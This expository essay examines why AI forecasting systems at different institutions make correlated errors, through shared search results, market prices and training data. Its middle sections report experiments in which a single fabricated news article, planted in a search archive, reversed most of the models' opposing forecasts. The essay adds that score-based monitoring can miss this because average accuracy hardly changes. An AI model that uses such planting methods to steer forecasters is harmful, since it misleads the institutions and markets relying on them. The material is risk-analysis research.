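In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) use a pipeline they consider representative of systems in use. The model writes five queries, and the search returns the 20 articles closest in meaning. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, keeps at most ten, and condenses them into notes. It then makes five forecasts from the notes, and the software reports the median. Many newer systems use agentic search, in which the model looks at the first results before deciding what to search for next.

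The two banks can easily end up relying on the same evidence, even though they can differ at every step and another query or a stricter selection can bring in another article. If they use the same search provider, its ranking may put the same pages on top for differently worded queries. One news agency's report on the Commission's objections may also appear on fifty sites under different headlines, so banks with no web page in common can still depend on the same journalist. And if both models look up a prediction market on the merger, they find the same price.

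In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded some of these choices for GPT-5.4 on questions about whether a share price would end in a given range. In 91.8% of the forecasts, the model used the same method, which treats the price as moving randomly from its current level and calculates the chance that it ends in the range. The method needs a figure for volatility, the typical size of the price swings. Some forecasts took it from option prices, some from past price changes, and some combined the two. Both figures come from trading in the same share, so using different ones adds less variety than it appears to.

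The forecasts differed more in their use of news. For questions that resolved on 22 April 2026, only about half of the model's forecasts took account of news about a ceasefire with Iran, although that news drove much of the market's rise and often appeared in the search summaries. So there is still some variation in how forecasts use a news item even when the search returns it each time. This fraction is only a rough guide to how far two banks would differ on one question, because the forecasts concerned different companies' shares and another language model classified them.

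### How much a better search is worth

Competition puts little pressure on institutions to share a prompt, but more pressure to search in the same way. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several copies of a model search the news independently and a supervising copy looks into their disagreements. The paper compares two unnamed commercial search providers on questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. The model either wrote three fixed queries in advance or used agentic search, which let it keep adjusting its queries. The table gives the Brier scores.

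| Search provider | Fixed queries | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Provider B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| Provider A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

Without any search, the score was 0.1230. Switching from provider B to provider A improved the score by about 0.004, slightly more than switching from fixed to agentic search and about as much as averaging ten runs instead of using one. These gains are small, but an institution that wants the best score would choose provider A, and so would its competitors.

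The tests used past events, so a search could return a page updated after the event. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every result their checks flagged barely changed the score. They also ran the system on markets that were still open, where no such leak is possible. On the 64 that had closed by the end of the test, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The score without search is worse than answering 50% every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that search matters much more when the events lie well beyond the model's training data.

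More recent models show a similar benefit. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions, all asked as of 1 July 2026, and retrieval improved every model's score. Models that opened more pages per question tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.83), while the gain was hardly related to how well a model had forecast without search. Institutions therefore have a reason to search thoroughly as well as to pick a good provider.

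Wang and colleagues also found that on about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without retrieval. Some of this is bad luck, since even a correct forecast of 25% does worse than 50% whenever the event happens. But Wang and colleagues traced some of the failures to how the models used evidence. Sometimes a model relied on unofficial reports that a newer official statement contradicted, and sometimes it followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. An institution can't avoid a wrong consensus by switching to another company's model if that model finds the same consensus on the web.

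Retrieval can itself create a shared error. Lu and Zhang built forecasters on small open models and tested them on 500 questions, of which only 15% resolved as "yes". With one model, retrieval raised the average forecast from 33% to 49% and worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. With a model from another family, the average rose from 42% to 48% and the score also got worse. News coverage of a possible event seems to have made the models rate the event as more likely, whatever the articles reported. Retrieval did not worsen the forecasts of the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested, so this bias may matter mainly for institutions that run small models on their own computers.

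### Market prices as evidence

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a merger goes through and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 62 cents then serves as a forecast of roughly 62%. The price combines what many traders know, so it is very useful for a forecaster to look up.

Alur and colleagues tested forecasts with and without search, and with and without the market price, on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. A model without search scored 0.116 (lower is better). Adding the market price to its prompt, still without any news, improved the score to 0.103. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have been more accurate if it had repeated the price. With agentic search, adding the price improved the score from 0.085 to 0.075.

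A simple calculation shows why the price improves each forecast and also ties the forecasts together. Suppose an institution mixes its own forecast with the price and gives the price a weight of w. If its own error has variance σ², the price's error has variance τ², and the two are unrelated, the mixture's error has variance (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ². The weight that makes this as small as possible is

**w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)**

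The more accurate the price is relative to the institution's own forecast, the more weight w it should get. If a second institution weights the price the same way, both mixtures contain the same price error, with variance w²τ². The correlation between the two institutions' errors is this variance divided by the variance of the whole mixture. At the best weight, the correlation equals w.

Suppose 100 institutions and the price all have unrelated errors of typically 10 percentage points. Each institution should give the price half the weight, which cuts its typical error to about 7 points. But the institutions are then more likely to be wrong together, because they share the price's error. Their errors now have a correlation of 0.5, and the error of their average rises from 1 point to about 5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites similar findings from studies of human crowds, where seeing other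 people's predictions could reduce the diversity of opinions and make the crowd's average less accurate.

A common price makes independent forecasters more alike, but it can reduce the error of institutions that already use the same model and make the same mistakes. If all 100 institutions are off by the same 10 points, mixing in a price with unrelated errors of the same size reduces their shared error to about 7 points.

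The truth is probably somewhere in between. On a larger set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that the best mixture gave the price a weight of 0.67 and the AIA Forecaster 0.33. The mixture scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the system, so their errors were at least partly different. On the 76 questions, the best weight for the price was only 0.14, with a wide margin of error. How much a shared price makes institutions' forecasts alike therefore depends on the market.

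A forecaster can still track the market when prices are kept out of its input. In the test on open markets, Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites, and search reduced the typical gap between forecast and price from about 30 percentage points to 23. One would expect this if the system finds the same news as the traders. The smaller gap is mostly a good sign, since the prices are fairly accurate, but it also means that the system is likely to be wrong in the same direction as the traders when the news misleads them.

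Banks that calculate value at risk share market prices too. But a bond's closing price only records what people paid. When a bank's estimate of its losses is wrong, it is usually because the future did not resemble the past. A prediction-market price is already an answer to the forecaster's question, so an institution that relies on it takes on the traders' mistakes along with their knowledge. However, the institution can give the price little weight, whereas a bank cannot value its portfolio without prices.

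### How weather centres check their observations

Weather centres also base their forecasts on shared observations, so a faulty instrument could in principle mislead all of them at once. This seldom happens because each centre checks the readings before using them.

Suppose a ship in the North Atlantic reports a pressure of 962 hectopascals. The average at sea level is about 1,013. The centre's software first checks that such a value is possible and that the ship's reported position is at sea. It then compares the reading with the centre's forecast for that place and hour, made a few hours earlier. If the forecast was 1,012, either the forecast or the reading is wrong. Suppose two other ships within 100 kilometres report 1,011 and 1,013 and only light winds. Pressure as low as 962 so close by would cause violent winds at both ships, so the software discards the reading or gives it almost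 no weight. If the other ships had reported falling pressure and gales, it would have kept the reading and corrected the forecast. Centres also track the quality of each station's readings and exclude stations that are often wrong.

If a storm deepens faster than forecast, an accurate barometer can look broken, and the checking software may reject the most valuable reading available. But each centre compares readings with its own forecast, so the centres won't necessarily all make the same mistake.

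A language-model forecaster that retrieves a false report has only weak substitutes for these checks. It has no picture of the world after its knowledge cutoff to compare the report with, and physical laws don't determine which fines a regulator can impose or which ministers can resign. Other reports may agree with the false one, but ten news sites may have copied the same agency, whereas two ships' barometers take separate measurements. The closest substitute for a station's record is the publisher's reputation, but Lu and Zhang found that it made almost no difference to their small models' forecasts. False articles moved the forecasts by an average of 0.215 when they were labelled as coming from a major wire service, and by 0.212 when the same articles were labelled as coming from an obscure site.

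The same forecasters also made badly wrong forecasts based on some genuine news. Lu and Zhang give the example of a reported letter of apology from Ukraine's president to Donald Trump, which suggested a different outcome from the one that occurred. Nobody had planted the story, and any institution with the same pipeline could have found it.

Recent large models have the same difficulty in checking reports. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four of them one news passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. They were much better at comparing passages. When told that exactly one of five was false, they identified it 94% of the time, but in actual use nobody can tell them how many are false.

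### What one false article does

Zhang and Stadie's main experiment measured how false articles affect forecasts. Five models from five companies answered 183 questions about share prices, and four of them also answered 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. Each question came with a fabricated news article that pointed in one direction, and Zhang and Stadie compared each model's forecasts with and without it. A reversal is a forecast that switches to the article's direction after first pointing the other way. For a share, this means changing between a predicted rise and a predicted fall. For a yes-or-no question, it means crossing 50%.

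Placing the article directly in the model's input among four genuine passages reversed 82% of the opposing stock forecasts and 74% of the opposing market forecasts. The 82% combines three of the models; the rates for the other two were 75% and 97%. On market questions, the rates for all four models were between 73% and 77%. Repeating the stock forecasts without the article reversed 17%. A genuine article in the same position changed only about a third as many forecasts as the false one, so most of the effect came from the false claim rather than from adding a document.

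These rates can turn an evenly divided group into one that largely agrees. Suppose 100 banks forecast a share's return, 50 predict a rise and 50 a fall, and all of them then receive a false article about a large fine. At the rates from the stock results, about 41 of the 50 that predicted a rise would switch to a fall. About 45 of the other 50 would still predict a fall, because 90% of the forecasts that already agreed with an article still agreed with it afterward. In total, about 86 banks would then predict a fall. Repeating the forecasts without the article would also change some answers, but about equally in both directions, so the group would stay as divided as before.

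The false event was the stated reason for 95% of the single-search forecasts, and only 6% of the written explanations expressed doubt that it had happened. In a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, the supervising model noted weak sourcing in 29% of the runs. But the system replaces the average forecast with the supervisor's only when the supervisor reports high confidence, which it did in 10 of 300 runs.

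People make this mistake too. Zhang and Stadie mention a fake press release from September 2021 that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story. Traders shared sources long before they had language models. But human readers vary in how much they believe, whereas all the models in this experiment usually changed their forecasts. Zhang and Stadie did not test people on the same articles, so nobody knows how large the difference is.

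### Thorough searching and common exposure

A false article can only affect forecasters that find it. To measure how often they do, Zhang and Stadie put each article in a news archive and let the forecasters search as usual. One forecaster searched once and used the top five passages. The others were rebuilt versions of two leading systems, AIA and xAI's Grok-based system. The AIA version ran ten agents, separate copies of a model that each searched up to six times. The xAI version made eight independent forecasts, also with up to six searches each. The table shows how often each forecaster found the false article and what share of the opposing forecasts reversed.

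| Questions | Single search: found / reversed | AIA version: found / reversed | Grok version: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

Using ten agents with different queries makes the system likely to find any given article, even though having each agent search the news in its own way looks like a safeguard. If one search has a 17% chance of finding an article, the chance that at least one of ten independent searches finds it is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Real searches overlap, so this is only a rough estimate, but it is close to the measured 88%.

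Correlated failure depends on the chance that two institutions both find the false article. If each has a 17% chance of finding it with a single search, the chance that both do is about 3% when their searches are unrelated and 17% when they always return the same pages. If each uses the AIA version, which has an 88% chance, the chance that both find it is between 77% and 88%. A system can therefore vary its own searches and still end up with the same evidence as every other system that searches as thoroughly.

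Thorough searching also offers some protection because it brings in more genuine news. The false article was only one of about 22 passages given to each AIA agent, compared with one of five in the single search. When Zhang and Stadie gave both forecasters the article, it reversed 54% of the AIA version's opposing stock forecasts and 80% of the single search's. This helps explain why the two had the same overall rate of 33% on stocks, although the AIA version found the article five times as often.

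Although the rates are equal, the AIA version's reversals would be more likely to make banks fail together. About 20% of the single search's opposing stock forecasts reversed even when it had not found the article, because many predicted returns were so close to zero that a small random change could reverse them. Across a hundred banks, these random reversals would go in both directions and partly cancel out. Zhang and Stadie attribute most of the AIA version's reversals to the article, which would push all the banks the same way.

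The choice of model also mattered. When it was certain to receive the article, the Grok version reversed 60% of opposing stock forecasts with the three models that Zhang and Stadie used in most experiments, and 93% with Grok 4.20. Its higher rates in the table may therefore come partly from the model, not only from how the system searches.

The systems may find the false articles at quite different rates on the real web. Zhang and Stadie used frozen archives of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so a false article had few competitors. They rebuilt both systems from published descriptions, without live web access, although Stadie had helped build the original AIA Forecaster. They did not test the live systems because that would have meant planting false financial news on the open web. Competing coverage appears to make a large difference in their data. On questions about whether a price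 would be above a certain level, the archive held many genuine price reports, and the search returned the false article in only 5% of cases.

The articles pointed in the right direction about half the time, so average accuracy hardly changed. This is a problem for anyone who monitors forecasters by their scores.

### When separate searches reduce the risk

The clearest way to keep a false report from reaching every forecaster is to have them search different collections. In another test, Zhang and Stadie divided the archive into eight parts and let each of eight runs search only one part. The median of the eight runs reversed 14% of the time when the false article was in one part, and 82% of the time when all eight runs received it. Similarly, if eight banks used separate indexes and a false report appeared in one of them, only one bank would find it.

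Dividing the system among separate indexes also made it respond about a third less to genuine new reports, because most of its runs could not find them either. A bank that uses a different index may simply get a worse one, like provider B in the Bridgewater test. The bank then bears the whole loss of accuracy, while most of the benefit of being different goes to the rest of the system. Separate indexes also help only with reports that stay in one index, and news agencies try to distribute the same story as widely as possible.

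Private sources can supply independent evidence, as a second ship's barometer does, if they bear directly on the question. In a test on 41 stock questions, 86% of forecasts agreed with a false article they were given. Adding a second false article that argued the opposite lowered this to 44%, but adding a genuine article that did not contradict the first left it at 87%. The forecasts stayed as confident as before, and the test did not show whether a true article would correct a false one. Still, it suggests that a bank whose own records contradict a public report would often forecast differently from its competitors, while a bank that only adds background material would not. A news database that every large bank subscribes to hardly counts as a private source.

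Institutions can also search at different times. Suppose a false report stays online for six hours before the publisher corrects it, and 100 banks each update a forecast once a week. If they update at random hours, about four of them will find the report. If they all update at eight on Monday morning, all 100 will find about one such report in 28, and none will find the rest. The average number of misled banks is the same, but the common schedule can mislead all of them at once. Central bank meetings, quarterly accounts and supervisors' deadlines push institutions towards a common schedule.

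## Common training data and similar errors

If a bank searches different sources from its competitors and buys its model from a different company, its forecasts will still resemble theirs if the models make the same mistakes. Models from different companies often do give the same wrong answers. The companies compete and keep the details of their training secret, but they build their models from much the same material by much the same methods.

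### Possible causes

Companies train language models in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses example instructions with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

Each stage of development could make different companies' models alike. Companies draw pretraining data from the same public web, so their collections overlap. If most articles from 2021 described inflation as temporary, every company's model probably learned from some of them. Preference training may reward the same habits across companies, such as a balanced tone or a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Almost all leading models also use the same basic architecture, the transformer. Companies can also train on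 text that other companies' models generated, either deliberately, because it is cheap, or by accident, because the web now contains so much of it.

Similar errors are easier to find than to explain. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four companies' models made similar mistakes about the world's writing systems across 12,000 answers, and attributes this to overlap in their training text. But the study did not vary the text, and isolating a cause requires changing one factor while keeping the others fixed. Researchers can rarely afford to pretrain a large model for this purpose, so these experiments use small open models.

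Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, though even grouping by pretraining produced only loose clusters. On a clustering score with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping.

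OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of these differences separately. They trained small models with two very different architectures on the same text, and models with the same architecture on different texts. They then compared each model's error in predicting ordinary text with its error in predicting the correct answers to test questions. Changing the text shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the architecture hardly affected it. An unusual architecture alone may therefore do little to make a supplier's errors different. This is only an inference, because the study measured average error, and two models with the same average can fail on different questions.

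The evidence on preference training conflicts. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two model families at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar after fine-tuning, and preference training made them only slightly more so. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar test of another family, with ten answers to each of 200 questions. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group of similar wording was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4% after preference training. Both studies compare a model's answers with its own other answers to the same prompt, so they provide evidence about run-to-run noise but don't show that preference training makes two companies' models more alike.

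Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of training on another company's outputs, though neither does so fully. Fortier and colleagues added metaphors written by Anthropic's Claude to the fine-tuning data of a small Llama model. After training on one copy of a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the Llama model did not use it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It learned the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies. When the added metaphors used images that were already common in the model's answers, a single example raised their share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Itzhak and colleagues also compared models that other developers had fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These models' biases still depended more on their pretraining than on whether they had been trained on ShareGPT. A small amount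 of another model's text therefore seems to strengthen existing tendencies more than it creates new ones. Neither result is strong evidence about what happens when a company trains its model largely on a competitor's answers.

Researchers have isolated an effect of pretraining on small models' biases, but it remains a plausible conjecture that overlapping pretraining text causes different companies' large models to make the same forecasting errors. Researchers could test this directly by pretraining some models on the same text and others on separate texts, then comparing their forecasts.

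### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models make the same errors, across more than 350 models. Most of their data come from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they took the questions both models answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

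On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often, even after controlling for shared developers. On HELM, two models both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On this evidence, a bank that switches from one leading developer to another gains little independence. These are associations, though, and accurate models may differ from weak ones in many other ways.

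Two models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A bank that checked one model's answers with the other would have had almost no independent check.

One objection is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of all mistakes on a question go to one wrong option and 15% to each of the other two. Two models whose mistakes are otherwise unrelated will then agree in 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%, of the cases where both are wrong. This accounts for most of the gap between 33% and 60%.

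Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this kind of explanation in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the same leaderboards. Garg is an author of both studies. The team fitted a statistical model in which every answer option has its own difficulty, then calculated how much the language models' errors still correlated. The correlations fell sharply, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

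This doesn't prove that the errors are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, their errors seemed almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data cannot show whether the errors are independent. On the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers rather than the subjects they were good at, so difficulty did not explain all of the similarity.

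If banks act on the same wrong answer, they fail together, whether the question was hard or their models shared a blind spot. The cause matters when comparing models with the analysts they replace. Analysts would probably also have failed on a question that was hard for everybody, and changing supplier wouldn't help, but some analysts might have avoided a mistake caused by the models' shared blind spot.

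Multiple-choice tests can also create patterns in the errors models share. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one small model answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern of joint errors beyond overall skill followed the answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern still followed the letters rather than the questions. When an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders of the options, a marginal pattern remained, largely from near-duplicates such as successive versions of one model. Forecasts have no answer letters, but models could similarly favor round numbers or "yes".

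The link between accuracy and agreement suggests that models will become more alike as they improve, and researchers have seen a similar pattern among simulated traders. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended requests on 25 measures of content and style. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more like one another. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, though they became closer in overall meaning.

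On a scale where 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, similarity in overall meaning averaged 0.905, while one measure of overlap in wording averaged 0.341. Two models can explain their reasoning in different words and both forecast 35%, so institutions should not take different wording as a sign that forecasts are independent.

### Forecast errors and chance

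Unlike multiple-choice questions, whose answers are already known, forecasts concern events that haven't happened yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received some background with each question but could not search.

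Spiro found that three language models made similar errors, and describes them as "a single oracle with noise". He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74, and the average of all three was 0.77. Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average was then 0.78.

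As in the earlier coin-toss example, this measure counts chance in the outcomes as a shared error. Suppose each of many events has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters give probabilities that scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecasters share no mistake, but every outcome is 0.5 away from the correct forecast. This adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance of each forecaster's error and to the covariance of their errors. The independent scatter adds 0.01 to each variance and nothing to the covariance, so the measured correlation is 0.25 / 0.26, or about 0.96.

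In general, the measured correlation is

**r = (v + ρσ²) / (v + σ²)**

As in the first section, σ² and ρ are the variance and correlation of errors relative to the justified probability. The variance due to chance, v, is the average of q(1 − q), where q is each event's justified probability. The formula assumes the forecasters have no advance knowledge of the outcome. Even if ρ is zero, r can be close to 1 when the forecasters are accurate and the events are uncertain.

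Nobody can observe v directly, but it was probably no higher than 0.084, the Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions. That score includes both chance and the crowd's own errors. The three models' Brier scores and average biases imply that a model's error had a variance of about 0.162, of which 0.125 was common to a typical pair. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures leaves 0.078 and 0.041, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. If v was lower, the correlation was higher, up to the published 0.77.

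A correlation between 0.5 and 0.77 would still be substantial, but this calculation measures the models against what the crowd knew. Metaculus users could read the news and the models could not, so part of the models' shared error comes from lacking recent information. Banks whose models search the web would remove some of this error. The correlation could be much lower than 0.5 if measured against the information the models had, but Spiro's data cannot be used to estimate how much lower.

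The study's better evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", GPT-4o by an average of 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Random variation in the outcomes would typically move an average over 568 questions by less than 2 points. The correlation doesn't reflect this shared bias because its calculation subtracts each model's average error. Three banks using models from three different suppliers would all have overestimated, at least on questions like these and without search. A bank that kept records of its forecasts could correct for such a bias if it were constant.

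The models' forecasts also differed more than the correlation suggests. The difference between two models' errors on a question equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels. The published scores imply that two models' probabilities typically differed by 25 to 29 percentage points. Disagreement this large makes averaging useful, because the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three.

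Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models' errors are about three to five times as correlated. He took the human range from a 2014 paper rather than calculating it for Metaculus users. If two people answered similar questions, with v at 0.08 and independent errors of typically 20 percentage points, Spiro's measure would give them a correlation of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or 0.67, even though they shared no mistakes. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models are more alike than people are.

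### Biases that people already had

Language models learn from human writing, so the errors they share may be ones that people were already making. Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared the models' average bias in each with that of the Metaculus crowd. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the models' biases and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, the models overestimated by 0.249 and the crowd by 0.250. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases.

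The correlation is based on only five subjects, and technology had only 16 questions from the earlier period. Chance outcomes can also make errors look similar. If unusually few technological events happened, both the crowd and the models will appear to have overestimated their likelihood. After ChatGPT appeared, the correlation fell to −0.28. The models' pattern seems to combine questions from both periods, about three quarters of them from the earlier one, so it shares more chance outcomes with the crowd's earlier pattern than with its later one. This could explain part of the drop even if people's forecasting did not change.

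*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models largely agree on which information in a text is important, but that their choices correlate only weakly with human ratings. Forecasting involves more than judging importance, but a forecasting model does have to decide which of the documents it finds matter most. Models from different companies might make that choice in the same way even where human analysts would not.

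Even if models inherited their average bias from people, replacing analysts with models could still make institutions more likely to fail together. A shared bias does less damage when individual judgements vary widely around it, and in the Bank of Italy experiment the human forecasters were about as inaccurate as the simulated ones but disagreed with one another far more.

People who consult models could also adopt the models' errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. He compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the eventual outcome. After he allowed for this, the movement towards the models was not statistically significant.

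The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It could also have missed copying because none of the three models existed in February 2023. At most, Metaculus users could have consulted earlier models with similar biases. They were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. The result is almost no evidence about how a current model's forecast would affect an analyst in 2026 who reads it before writing a report.

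### Shared assumptions in credit and weather models

The Gaussian copula, the formula that firms used to price mortgage-linked securities before 2008, shows how a change of supplier can fail to help. In its simplest version, the financial health of borrower i is

**Xᵢ = √a · M + √(1 − a) · Zᵢ**

Here M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold, and a is the correlation between any two borrowers' health.

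Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default. If the economy is so bad that there is only a 1% chance of a worse one, about 17% of the loans in a large pool default when a is 0.1, but about 41% default when a is 0.4. A security that loses money only when more than a quarter of the loans default therefore seems safe if a is 0.1 but risky if a is 0.4.

A bank that bought its pricing software from another vendor usually got the same formula, and often estimated the formula's parameter, a, from similar market prices or from the same years of rising house prices. Switching vendors therefore did not restore independence, but changing the modeling assumption could. Any analyst could change it, because the formula was public and a was a single number. Critics questioned the assumption before 2008. But traders also used the formula as a standard way to quote prices, so a bank that rejected it still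 had to deal with others who used it.

A language model may contain an equally important assumption, such as that house prices in different regions rarely fall together. But it has no single setting for that assumption that a bank could look up and change. The bank can write a different assumption into the prompt if somebody thinks of it.

Physics-based weather models use the same laws of motion and heat, but because those laws are correct, sharing them does not create shared errors. Errors can come from the approximate rules for clouds, rain and turbulence, which forecasting centres sometimes borrow from one another. The centres still make many choices separately, including how to merge observations into a starting state. Combining several centres' forecasts often improves on using one centre's, so changing supplier restores some independence in weather forecasting.

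The training data shared by machine-learned weather models is a closer parallel to common pretraining text. These models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes, instead of computing its physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the European centre's AIFS all learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1940. The European centre produced ERA5 by combining old observations with forecasts from one version of its physics-based model. ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's strongest winds, and models that learn from it tend to underestimate those winds. A weather service that replaces Google's model with Huawei's is likely to have the same problem. But it can measure the error in the next few hurricanes, and it can also run a physics-based model with a finer grid.

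*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that models that forecast infectious diseases also make similar errors when they belong to the same group. Error correlations were often above 0.95 within a group of similar models, but much weaker or even negative between groups. Switching to another model in the same group would hardly have changed a health ministry's forecast errors, while switching to another group could have changed them a great deal.

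### What a different language model adds

Language models from different companies seem to fall between these extremes. Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If every employer uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interviews. When 20 employers each used a model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got none. If the rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

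When employers used different models, the share of applicants rejected by every employer fell, but it remained far above the share for unrelated rankings. Some of this agreement must have been correct, because some applicants were unsuited to the job. Whether the models came from one company or several made a fairly small difference compared with whether all employers used the same model.

The best evidence for forecasts comes from Aitchison and colleagues, who tested combinations of model runs on 113 questions. The best combination of five runs used four different models. Three leading models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, gave similar probabilities. xAI's Grok 4 differed more, as did a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that the team had fine-tuned on forecasting questions.

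Aitchison and colleagues measured each model's contribution by removing it and finding the best combination of the remaining models. They scored forecasts on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% gets 0 points and perfect foresight gets 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered it by about 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. In a separate test with continuous weights, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model increased the gain to about 2.7.

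A bank that replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro would therefore have changed its forecasts less than one that chose Grok 4 or fine-tuned a model itself. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's pretraining may have been different, but they did not test this. The fine-tuned model was trained specifically to forecast, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used general instructions, so the fact that it stood out does not necessarily contradict their finding that pretraining influences bias more than fine-tuning does.

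The differences are small. A gain of 1.7 points is about what a forecaster would get from giving the eventual outcome a probability of 81% instead of 80% on every question. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best of 101 combinations using the same questions they scored them on, which tends to inflate the winner's score, and they give no margins of error. They consider the order of the contributions more reliable than their size. Every model received the same search results, so the test measures only how much independence a different model adds with the same evidence. Banks that also searched separately could differ more.

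The combination of models that is best for each bank may not be best for the banking system. If every bank adopts the same recommended mixture, each can become more accurate, but the banks no longer disagree with one another. Suppose two models each typically err by 10 percentage points, and their errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5. If half the banks use one model and half use the other, the two halves err in opposite directions on about one question in three. If every bank instead averages the two models, each bank's typical error falls to about 8.7 points, but all the banks err in the same direction on every question. The error of the banks' average forecast is the same in both cases.

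## Knowledge cutoffs and model updates

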